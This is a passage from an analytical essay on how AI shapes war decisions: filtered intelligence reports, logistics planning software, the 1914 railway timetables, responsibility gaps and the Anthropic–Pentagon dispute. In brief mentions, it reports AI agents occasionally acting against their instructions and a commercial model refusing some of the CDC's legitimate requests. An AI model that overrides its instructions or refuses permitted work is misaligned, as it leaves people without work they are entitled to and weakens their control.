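In an invented example, a ministry receives 40 reports on an adversary during a crisis, 20 alarming and 20 reassuring. A filter designed to catch threats has a 50% chance of passing each alarming report to the leader and a 10% chance of passing each reassuring one. On average, she will see 10 alarming reports and 2 reassuring ones. The chance that she sees no reassuring reports is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

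Suppose she starts out thinking an attack as likely as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose too that each alarming report should double the odds of an attack and each reassuring one should halve them. Someone who read all 40 reports would double the odds 20 times, halve them 20 times and finish at even odds. The leader has 10 alarming reports and 2 reassuring ones. If she takes them for a fair sample, she doubles ten times and halves twice:

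2^10 × (1/2)^2 = 2^8 = 256 to 1

She is now more than 99% sure that an attack is coming. Every report she read was genuine and she drew the right conclusion from each one, but she was mistaken only about how the reports had reached her.

If she knows the pass rates, the quick way to correct for them is to divide the number of reports she saw of each kind by the rate for that kind. Ten alarming reports divided by 0.5 makes 20, and two reassuring reports divided by 0.1 also makes 20, so the odds return to even. This fails in the 12% of cases where no reassuring reports reach her, because zero divided by 0.1 is still zero. If she saw ten alarming reports and nothing else, she would infer 20 alarming reports and no reassuring ones, for odds of about a million to one.

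A better method also counts the reports she did not see. If reports are independent and each is either alarming or reassuring, the doubling and halving imply that two-thirds of reports will be alarming when an attack is coming and one-third when it is not. The filter would then hold back about 63% of all reports if an attack were coming and about 77% if it were not. Each missing report is therefore weak evidence against an attack and multiplies the odds by about 0.83. Twenty-eight missing reports multiply them by roughly 0.005, which reduces 256 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. Even a leader who has seen ten alarming reports and no reassuring ones should conclude that the odds are a little over 3 to 1, rather than the 1,024 to 1 given by the uncorrected sum.

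To do this she needs to know that 40 reports came in and how often the filter passes each kind. The geospatial agency's label would not give her these numbers, because it describes only the report she is reading. As Whitworth described it, the label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the report or did both. A ministry could estimate the pass rates by having people read a random sample of what the filter rejected, though the rates would probably differ by subject and change whenever someone updated the software.

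The example is simpler than any real crisis, where reports are often not independent. Ten alarming reports may all come from the same intercepted telephone call, so even the corrected odds could be wrong. A filter that favours alarming reports may also be sensible, since missing an attack can do far more harm than a false alarm. The problem arises when a reader treats its output as a balanced sample. The arithmetic does not depend on AI, because a private secretary with the same pass rates would mislead the leader just as badly.

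### Logistics

Logistics affects the options presented to a leader. More than 85% of US combat power is in the continental United States, according to *Statement of General Randall Reed* (Reed, 2026), Senate testimony by the head of US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world. A president's military options in most distant crises therefore depend on how many aircraft and ships are available and how fast ports can unload them. Planning software computes whether a plan is feasible and when the forces would arrive, based on what must move, the vehicles available, and the capacity of ports and airfields.

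The United States has used computers in military logistics for decades. The best-known early AI project is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. According to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), it began as a test bed for research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Operation Desert Shield, the American build-up in Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait, made it urgent. Developers worked intensively through the autumn of 1990, and planners at Transportation Command and European Command used the tool that winter.

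Before DART, planners kept each deployment plan in a large database that was slow and awkward to change. According to Berliner and colleagues, creating or altering a plan often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. With DART, a planner could view the movements on a map, change the number of aircraft or the capacity of a port, and run a simulation at her own desk. The program graphed when forces would arrive and where a port's workload exceeded its capacity, so she could alter the plan and run it again. The time between running a simulation and acting on its results fell from days to minutes. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning*, a set of summaries of US Air Force papers, reports that the time needed to produce a whole deployment plan fell from four days to hours. Berliner and colleagues, writing in 1992, worked for DART's developers and had reason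 to praise it, but they conceded that older systems already performed all its major functions in some fashion.

DART was built to let planners consider more alternatives, which complicates the claim that selection by software narrows a leader's choice. A staff that can test ten plans in an afternoon will probably send leaders a better list than one that can barely finish a single plan. Berliner and colleagues thought the planner's ability to use the tool had become the main limit on analysis. They also expected easier access to the data to create a need for greater accuracy and consistency.

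Transportation Command now uses newer methods for similar work. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) describes the command's planning during the war with Iran, which badly disrupted the global network it depends on. In June DefenseScoop (2026) quoted Reed as saying that AI could generate options "faster and sooner" for the head of Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces. Reed also said that AI helps to predict sea states, and so to decide when to speed up or reroute a flow of ships. One paper that Air University summarises proposes software that would rework loading plans down to the individual aircraft after a disruption. Another proposes forecasting a unit's needs from its past supply requests, though this might work less well if the next war differs from the last.

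When feasibility software wrongly rejects a military plan, the error is harder to find than when it wrongly approves one. If a database wrongly lists a port as able to handle heavy armour, the software approves the plan and people discover the mistake when the ships arrive. If the database wrongly lists the port as closed, the software rejects the plan, the staff drop it, and the president chooses among the remaining options without hearing of it. Nobody tests the rejected plan, so nobody finds the error. Losing an option this way can push a government away from war if the plan was for an attack, or towards war if it was for a defensive deployment that might have deterred an attack.

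### Operations and the time to decide

Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders most want AI's help at the operational level, where they must quickly combine a lot of information to make life-and-death decisions. The systems for this work take in satellite images, sensor readings, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces. They produce a shared picture of the situation, predictions and, increasingly, proposed courses of action.

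Maven, the leading American example, uses AI to analyse large amounts of imagery and identify possible targets. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth says it is used mainly in the targeting cycle. Transportation Command also adopted it in 2025 to follow events in the areas it serves, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025). A shared platform keeps commands from working with contradictory maps, but it also lets a single error enter both the assessment of the enemy and the plan for moving forces. A minister who hears the same thing from the operations and logistics staffs might mistake it for independent confirmation when both got it from the same platform.

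Fused data can also go out of date without looking old, because a fused map can show a two-day-old position and a two-minute-old one with the same symbol. Grand-Clément warns that if collection can't keep up with events on the ground, new information may arrive late or not at all, and commanders may misjudge the situation.

NATO's Allied Command Transformation is developing Political-Military Assisted Decision Making (PM-ADM), a system that would bear more directly on political decisions. It would run around the clock, comparing open sources and data from older command systems with a structured model of what matters to the alliance, to pick out small signs that together might indicate a threat. The aim is earlier warning, which would give the alliance a chance to intervene before a crisis escalates. The system is designed to add its own inferences to its knowledge base. This makes it more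 useful over time, but a mistaken inference could then become a premise for the next one. The system might also overlook a threat that nobody had thought to put in the model.

Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, see a related danger in software that proposes operations. They are enthusiastic about AI and expect AI agents to become active participants in planning. But they point out that people simplify because their minds are limited, and that AI also simplifies because it optimises for a goal and for efficient computation. A staff that used AI mainly to reduce its data could go back to treating war as a predictable mechanism, a habit they want to break. They think the outcome depends on how officers decide to use the software.

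AI also affects how much time leaders have to think. Annett and Giordano use the term "operational velocity" for the way AI shortens the cycle of sensing, analysing and responding, and they expect this to affect political control over force as well as the pace of fighting. Faster staff work could give leaders more time, unless AI saves the adversary even more time. Suppose an adversary will be ready to attack in 48 hours and the leaders' staff need 30 hours to prepare options, which leaves the leaders 18 hours. If AI cuts the staff's work to 6 hours, the leaders have 42. If AI also lets the adversary get ready in 20 hours, the leaders have 14, fewer than they had without AI.

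Time compression is therefore dangerous mainly when both sides speed up, or when commanders use the time saved to act sooner. Annett and Giordano think that competition encourages this, because it makes institutions less willing to debate and reconsider. Losing that debate could be serious. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a much riskier course. Short deadlines also make leaders more dependent on what the software shows them, and may strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors.

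### The timetables of 1914

On 1 August 1914, just after Kaiser Wilhelm II had ordered the German army to mobilise, a telegram from his ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack the French. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke refused, warning that the Kaiser would end up with a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. The staff had spent a year planning how to move more than a million men by rail, almost all of them west, and Moltke insisted that nobody could improvise a new plan.

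A.J.P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) argues that railway schedules of this kind drove Europe's statesmen into a war they had not intended. Every step of the argument about AI seems to apply to these schedules too. The Kaiser held the formal authority, but his staff's planning had determined his options before he tried to choose. Yet nobody calls a timetable an actor in any interesting sense, or thinks that it shared the blame with Moltke. The fact that software constrains a president is therefore no reason to call it an actor either.

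After the war, General Hermann von Staabs, who had run the General Staff's railway section, disputed that the timetable was so rigid. He took Moltke's claim as a slur on his department and published a book in 1925 to refute it. In *The Guns of August* (1962), the historian Barbara Tuchman recounts that he used charts to show how, given notice on 1 August, he could have had four of the seven German armies in the east by 15 August. Staabs was defending his reputation and had years to work out on paper what Moltke would have had to order that evening. Still, his case suggests that Moltke presented a military judgment, that Germany must defeat France first, as a technical fact about trains. Other historians have argued against Taylor that statesmen understood fairly well what mobilisation would lead to and accepted the risk.

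Two further details weaken the idea that the timetable decided the matter. The General Staff had once kept a plan for a main deployment in the east, but stopped updating it in 1913. Its officers had thus removed that option through routine staff work more than a year before the Kaiser asked for it. The Kaiser also halted the advance into Luxembourg for some hours, over Moltke's protests. He let it resume only after a message from King George V made clear that the British offer had been a misunderstanding, so bad information mattered as much that evening as the trains did.

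### What AI adds to a timetable

The comparison with 1914 shows that the four steps cannot establish that AI is an actor with goals or duties. A timetable has neither, yet it passes Latour's test because the evening would have gone differently without it. Showing that AI is an actor in a stronger sense requires other evidence, such as the initiative of AI agents. The comparison does not undermine the boundary-shift argument, because the timetable is a striking example of selection settling a choice in advance.

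AI should make leaders freer than Wilhelm was in one respect. He was constrained by how long it took to replan, and by the early 1990s DART software could already cut much of that work from days to minutes. A general in Moltke's position today would find it harder to argue that his staff had no time to draw up an alternative.

AI can affect how a leader sees a threat as well as which responses she considers. In 1914, the railway timetable limited what the German army could do, but it did not affect what the Kaiser believed about British intentions. A headquarters today may use AI both to summarise an adversary's messages and to calculate which responses are feasible. If the summaries and calculations are biased in the same direction, the leader is less likely to notice a conflict between them.

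A timetable also stays the same until someone prints a new one, and an expert can read it. Staabs could challenge Moltke because both men understood the schedules, and Staabs could show line by line what other trains might have run. Experts told Grand-Clément that people find it harder to contest a result when there is no explanation of how an AI system produced it, and that they may distrust the system or rely on it too much. A software update could also change a filter's pass rates overnight without any general knowing that what he was reading had changed.

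Private secretaries differ in what worries them, so their biases may partly cancel out across several ministries. If all the ministries use the same model, its biases do not cancel out, but a single adjustment to the model could correct them everywhere.

Whether the boundary between human and machine roles has moved depends on what the software replaced. If AI FELIX took over mechanical filing, it took over very little judgment. If AI drafts the key judgments of an intelligence assessment, a program now does work that once required analysts to decide what mattered. Even then, some of the analysts' influence may have passed to other people, such as the engineer who sets a filter's threshold or the official who chooses the model. Whoever stopped updating the eastern plan in 1913 had similar power, probably without thinking about it.

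A handbook from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, describes AI as a decision-support tool and not an autonomous replacement for human judgment. That is accurate about who makes the formal decision, but it doesn't address how much of the judging took place before the decision-maker saw anything. Annett and Giordano recommend that planners and war-gamers consider how AI affects the way leaders perceive threats, which options stand out to them and how fast they decide. A war game could measure this fairly directly by giving two groups of officials the same 40 reports through different filters and comparing their choices.

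## The case for treating AI as a tool

Someone who thinks AI is a tool can accept that it influences leaders, as long as people remain responsible for the effects. Defenders of this view argue from responsibility, from the difference between prediction and judgment, and from law. These are mostly good arguments, but they don't establish which people direct the tool.

### Who can answer for a war

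The argument from responsibility has four premises:

1. Someone must answer for a decision to go to war.
2. Only a moral agent can answer for anything.
3. No existing AI system is a moral agent.
4. Leaders who see AI as an actor will feel, and claim, less responsibility than they really have.

The first three claims imply that people and institutions must answer for the whole decision, however much of the work a machine did. The last claim is about psychology, and it is why it matters what people call the machine.

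Erskine calls the danger *misplaced responsibility*, assigning duties or blame to something that cannot bear them. Governments did this long before AI. When they say that "the international community" must stop a massacre, they give the duty to a body that cannot make decisions, and no particular state has to act. Erskine also cites the political scientist Michael Barnett, who complained that guilty parties in world politics blame so many others that their own share shrinks to almost nothing. A president who thinks she is sharing a decision with a machine makes a similar mistake, because she feels only half responsible for a decision that is entirely hers.

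One of Erskine's examples is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic gun turret for the border with the North. An operator must type a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command before it can fire. The operator formally decides on every shot, but if she approves whatever target the gun picks out, she may come to think of herself as following its instructions. Erskine sees the same risk for governments that consult software about threats, casualties and costs before a war.

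Erskine and Miller think chatbots make this mistake more tempting because they seem to deliberate, understand and reflect on their own answers. In their view, language models do none of these things. They predict which symbol is likely to come next. A false answer is therefore not a malfunction, since even a true answer is an invention that "happens to correspond with reality". A leader who takes such output for reasoned judgment will defer to it more readily and may feel relieved of moral responsibility.

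This description now looks too dismissive. Models produce answers by predicting the next symbol, but that doesn't determine how well they reason, and the best ones reason well about hard problems. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the description, though. A system could assess a threat better than any human analyst, and it still wouldn't make sense to put it on trial. Better models may even make misplaced responsibility more likely, because leaders who defer to them will be right more often.

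The psychological premise has less support than the others. Erskine draws on the engineer Mary Cummings, who warned that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the results of their actions. This is plausible for an operator at a screen, but it is less clear that a prime minister's sense of responsibility depends on whether officials call AI a "tool" or an "actor". Calling AI a tool also gives people an excuse, since they have long blamed faulty equipment for their mistakes.

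### The responsibility gap

The argument also assumes that if a machine cannot answer for a war, some person can. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows how it behaves and can control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither could have foreseen or prevented, and blaming them would then be unjust. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover everything they do.

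Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered, and argued that no one could fairly take the blame. The programmers could not predict the weapon's choices and may have warned about its limits. The commander ordered an attack, but not the killing of prisoners. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their officers' control but not enough to deserve full blame.

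Like List's ferry example, this case threatens the tool view without turning the machine into an actor.

One reply is that the commander is to blame because she knew she was sending out a machine whose choices nobody could fully foresee, even though she could not foresee the particular killing. People blame a man who fires into a wood without looking, even if he had no idea who was there. On this view, the unpredictability that Matthias treats as an excuse is a reason to blame her. But recklessness is a lesser charge than murder, which is what the killing would have been if a soldier had done it, so some of the responsibility gap remains.

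Matthias's version also depends on machines that learn in the field, and not all language models on US military networks do. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, Judge Rita Lin accepted unrebutted evidence that the company's model, Claude, is static once deployed. It cannot change on its own and can only be replaced entirely by a new version. The Department of War and outside cloud companies test each version before anyone uses it in operations. Because testers can run the same model through any number of simulated crises beforehand, it is harder for commanders to claim that nobody could have known how it would behave. They can still sometimes claim this, because no set of tests covers every real crisis.

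Another reply is to hold institutions responsible rather than individuals, since most states are themselves moral agents on Erskine's account. A ministry may have known things that no single official knew. Suppose one office knew that a model exaggerated threats from a certain region, another knew that the minister relied on it, and nobody connected the two facts. The ministry is then at fault, even if each official did her job. But blaming an institution can let the individuals who made the decision escape responsibility.

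The gap should be narrower for most strategic decisions than for autonomous weapons, because a leader using decision support can usually ask for other opinions and can say no. It is widest in automated self-defence, where there may be no time for either. Even with decision support, an AI-drafted assessment would make a later investigation harder. The British inquiry into the Iraq war, led by Sir John Chilcot, found in 2016 that officials and ministers had presented judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. Chilcot could ask the people who drafted the intelligence assessments why they had written what they did. If a model had drafted them, he could have questioned the people who chose, tested and relied on it, but none of them could have explained from memory why a particular sentence was there. Investigators could at least have run the model again if officials had kept the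 exact version and its inputs.

### What Erskine's criterion requires of an agent

The premise that no AI system is a moral agent rests on Erskine's 2024 judgment that none had reflexive autonomy, the ability to revise its own aims and act on its own reasons. AI agents have improved greatly since then. The best agents of late 2026 complete long software projects, abandon plans that fail, and write code that developers use to build later AI systems. They also decline some requests and occasionally do things their instructions forbid.

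None of this is enough for reflexive autonomy. An agent that abandons a failed plan is still pursuing the same goal. One that writes code for its successor comes closer to revising its own rules, but engineers set the purpose and decide whether to use the code. An agent that disobeys may be malfunctioning or pursuing some other goal, and neither shows that it considered its instructions and found reasons against them.

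An AI model's refusals may reflect its supplier's choices rather than moral judgment. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the general commercial version, which Anthropic had not tailored for government work. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to let the agency use the model for its mission, whereas an official who refused an order on principle would be harder to deal with.

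Read literally, Erskine's criterion rules out Claude, because she writes of machines revising their code and a deployed model cannot alter itself. But people cannot rewrite their neurons either. They revise their aims by thinking, and an agent can write down objections to its instructions and act on them within a single task. It is hard to establish whether such objections are the agent's own or only the product of its training, and Erskine offers no test for telling the difference. An outside source cannot be enough to disqualify them, since people get many of their own values from parents and schools.

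Better evidence would be a system that rejected a rule it had learned in training and gave its reasons. It would have to keep its new position in unrelated tasks and under pressure, without having been trained to do so. There is no clear public case of an agent doing all this. Erskine's verdict therefore still holds, although it depends more on an unclear criterion than it did in 2024. Even if an agent met that criterion, the leaders who used it would still be responsible, just as a general who delegates an attack to a competent colonel remains responsible for the attack.

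### Prediction and judgment

Defenders of the tool view can also argue that AI only provides an input to decisions that people make. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide decision-making into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction uses available information to fill in what is missing, while judgment determines what one wants and how much each outcome matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgment more valuable in war. Their account supports the tool view if decisions on war require judgment about ends and AI supplies only predictions.

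A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a program estimates a 30% chance that an enemy will attack this week, and a government is considering whether to strike first. Leaving aside whether that would be lawful, let H be the harm that a first strike would prevent if the attack is really coming. Let W be the harm of starting a war that would otherwise not have happened. Striking first does less expected harm than waiting only if

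0.3 × H > 0.7 × W

so H must be more than about 2.3 times W. A minister who thinks that H is three times W should favour the strike, and one who thinks it is only twice W should favour waiting, although both accept the forecast completely. Better data might change the 30%, or their estimates of the casualties on each side. It could not tell them how to weigh their own citizens' lives against those of the enemy's civilians.

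James Johnson, a scholar of strategy at the University of Aberdeen, also doubts the predictions. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) draws on the American strategist John Boyd, who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson stresses orientation, the mixture of culture, experience and new information through which people make sense of what they see, whereas popular versions of Boyd's idea mostly stress going round the loop faster than the enemy. He argues that machine learning lacks this background and that its predictions get worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war. He also cites Clausewitz's point that an enemy reacts, so patterns in its past behaviour may not last.

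It's harder to say that language models lack cultural background than it was in 2022, because they learn from enormous amounts of history, diplomacy and military writing. Sparse data is still a problem, because there have been very few nuclear crises and reading more books about them doesn't give a model more cases to learn from.

The main objection to the argument from judgment is that many systems do more than predict. To rank a blockade above an air strike, a program must weigh the harms of each, so it must contain something like the ratio of H to W. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* itself says the line between machine prediction and human judgment is likely to blur. Defenders of the tool view can reply that the ratio came from a person. In an ordinary planning program, an engineer typed it in, and a minister can ask to see it and have it changed.

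That reply is weaker for a language model. Nobody typed in its ratio. The ratio emerged from the texts the model learned from and its later training, and it may change with the wording of the question. A minister who asks such a model for a recommendation therefore doesn't know whose judgment it reflects. This is close to Smith's point that AI affects how people interpret their own purposes. One remedy is to ask the model only for forecasts. Another is to have staff show how the ranking changes with the ratio, so the minister can see which values the recommendation depends on.

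A person can defend human judgment without liking the word "tool", as Johnson does. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (Johnson, 2025) rejects the idea that decision-support systems are passive and describes them as "active participants in an evolving decision ecology". Johnson still wants AI to support human decisions rather than replace them, and he proposes compulsory override mechanisms and training suited to the setting. He seems to mean that these systems are actors in the causal sense, since he worries about how they affect people's moral reasoning and does not suggest blaming them.

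### State and command responsibility

The legal argument begins with a rule that the UN's International Law Commission codified in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a navy fields an automated system, the law treats the system as equipment and its use as part of the navy's conduct. The state cannot escape responsibility by saying that the software chose the target, any more than by saying that a lieutenant ignored his orders.

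In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the computerised Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran brought a case before the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to victims' families without admitting legal liability. The two governments did not first have to determine how much of the mistake was due to the crew and how much to the way the system displayed its data.

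Commanders also answer for events they did not control. The captain of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was asleep in his cabin when his ship collided with a container ship off Japan in 2017, killing seven sailors. The Navy removed him from command and brought criminal charges against him, which it dropped in 2019. The military can thus hold an officer accountable even when no criminal court convicts him.

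The best objection to the legal argument rests on that difference. In criminal law, command responsibility makes a commander liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine may not cover a commander whose machine causes the harm. Prosecutors would have to show that her own use of the machine was a crime. The crime of aggression applies to leaders, but a president who honestly believed a model's false warning of an attack might lack the necessary intent. The state could then owe reparations for an unlawful war while no individual faced punishment.

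A defender of the tool view can answer that the same could have happened if human spies had given the false warning. Criminal law has never guaranteed that someone will be found guilty for every unlawful war, and governments also use dismissal, inquiries and elections to hold people to account. This seems right, though it means the law is clearer about who must pay compensation than about who is guilty.

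A workable practice for assigning responsibility is relevant evidence even if it is a legal convention that legislators could change, because the word "tool" is about where responsibility lies. The practice works less well if someone other than the state is directing the machine.

### Whose tool is it?

A company that trains a model determines much of its behaviour before any government uses it. The company chooses which requests the model should refuse, how cautious it is by default and what the next version will be like. The CDC encountered one of these choices by accident. A defence ministry that uses the same model in a crisis may be relying on other such choices without noticing.

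Suppliers also change their policies. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, while keeping a ban on using its models for weapons. Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Both changes gave armed forces more freedom, but either company may later want to restore its restrictions.

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War was about who may set such limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the District Court, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

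Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wanted to.

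Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth publicly accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from contracts for national security systems. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, argued the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

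The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, supported the government in court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He said the people most accountable to the public should define the terms of war.

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, see what the department asked the model, or enforce the two bans by technical means. The government had largely given up its claim about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other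 "black box" model, so its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

The appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a separate case under another procurement law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court upheld the department's exclusion of Claude on 25 September by two votes to one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, one of the judges later in the majority stressed that the model was unpredictable and the other called it "a fundamental black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that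 distrusted a model could simply stop doing business with its maker.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The exclusion under the second law was still in force then. Vincent (2026) had reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work to other suppliers.

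Both sides treat Claude as a tool and disagree about who may limit its use. With a ban written into a contract, the military knows in advance what it may not do with the product, whereas a requirement to telephone the supplier during an operation would make the company part of the decision. Michael's account of the December meeting is the best evidence for the government's fear of a veto. Judge Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond enforcing its usage policy. The judges' worry about unpredictability is reasonable too, but it applies to every supplier of such models, so switching suppliers does not remove it.

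Neither of Anthropic's bans would have stopped officials from using Claude to help assess whether to go to war, since the terms allowed intelligence analysis. The company would have influenced that assessment through how it trained the model. A clause permitting all lawful uses does not reduce this influence, because it governs what officials may ask without changing how the model tends to answer.

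### Decision sovereignty

One proposal for dealing with this kind of dependence is *decision sovereignty*, the idea that a state should control the data, models and settings that shape its most serious decisions, as well as the final choice. A ministry could keep its own copy of a model, test every replacement on its own cases before accepting it, and specify in writing what the model should refuse. It would also need a second supplier ready to take over.

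The Department of War already had some of this control over Claude, since the deployed model was static and the department helped test each version. But it had no quick way to stop using the model. Its chief information officer allowed up to 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, which is too long for a government that discovers a serious fault in its model during a crisis.

Smaller states would find decision sovereignty harder to achieve, because few can afford to train a leading model. Even NATO depends on an American company for Maven. A government that relies on a foreign supplier could instead run an open model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. That would protect it if the supplier withdrew service, but the model would still behave as its developers trained it to unless the government could retrain it.

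Greater state control also removes a possible restraint on the state. Amodei objected to mass surveillance partly because the law had not caught up with the technology, and taking away a supplier's right to object does not update the law. Thayer answers that accountable officials should set the terms, which is convincing where legislatures and courts can check those officials. The case for decision sovereignty is much weaker for an unaccountable government, because its suppliers may be among the few people able to refuse its demands.

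## The case for treating AI as a new actor, alone or jointly with people

Writers who call military AI an actor object to the word "tool" because it leaves out too much of what the software does. AI now does some of the reasoning that used to define a strategist, and AI agents take steps that no person chose. Some of these writers add that people and machines now make decisions together, so it is a mistake to ask which of them decided. Few of the writers who call AI an actor would hold it legally responsible for what it does.

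### Doing a strategist's work

Smith, in Military Strategy Magazine, puts aside the question of whether AI understands anything in the way a person does and looks only at what it can do. Smith's definition of strategy doesn't require the one who relates ends to means to be human. An argument for calling AI an actor follows quickly:

1. Strategy consists of tasks such as interpreting aims, questioning assumptions, generating alternatives and evaluating them.
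2. AI systems now perform some of these tasks.
3. Anything that performs them takes part in strategy, whatever it is made of.

Intelligence, the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information, is becoming cheap and widely available, but Smith distinguishes it from judgment and leaves open whether AI could ever exercise judgment itself. Smith leaves authority and responsibility to a second essay.

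There is fairly good evidence that AI can generate alternatives. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in less than a minute. Its plans were 97% viable, meaning they could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. The comparison favors the software, because its vendor had cleaned the data and translated the written material beforehand. The trial also lasted only two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Even so, the system was doing work that planners train for years to do.

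The claim that AI interprets aims has less evidence behind it, but it's easy to see how it could happen. Suppose a cabinet tells its staff to "restore deterrence". A planning system can't compare options against that phrase until it turns it into something more definite, such as the number of enemy launchers destroyed or the number of days without an attack. A bombing raid might score better on the first measure and a private warning on the second. Staff officers make such choices all the time and argue about them, but a language model can make one in the middle of a longer answer without anyone noticing.

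One objection is that performing one task of a role doesn't amount to filling the role, just as a pocket calculator that does an accountant's addition isn't an accountant. A defender of Smith's approach can answer that it depends on how many of the tasks the machine performs, and that if a system did everything a strategist does, it would be odd to deny it the title because of what it was made of. That seems right about planning. But strategy serves political purposes that someone must have the standing to set, and a system that is excellent at working out how to hold a strait might still have no standing to decide that the strait is worth a war.

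*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, objects more broadly that war is "a fundamentally human enterprise" shaped by judgment, culture, politics and ethics. This objection is more convincing about the purposes of war than about its planning, because the Nellis trial suggests that a machine can plan well without belonging to a human culture.

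Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that AI changes the human strategist because it "reconstitutes rather than augments" command judgment. They are thinking of what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to take in a whole situation at a glance, which commanders acquire by practice. If software does the work they used to practise on, switching it off will not restore the lost skill. This would be a serious loss, but it is weak evidence that the software is an actor in any demanding sense, since tools can also weaken skills, as satellite navigation has done to many people's map reading.

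Smith's argument gives AI a larger part in strategy than the Kaiser's railway timetable had, because AI, unlike a timetable, can make proposals. The argument doesn't show that AI pursues goals, and the case for that rests on AI agents.

### Agents in the kill chain

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that some agents built on language models would leave people without real control over parts of the process that leads to a strike, because these agents choose their own next steps. Her main example is data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture. The American company Anduril already sells a data fusion system called Lattice, though Davidovic knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. She was partly predicting when she wrote in April 2026. In June the Pentagon launched Agent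 Network. According to Richards and Arrington, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options within seconds, while people select the targets.

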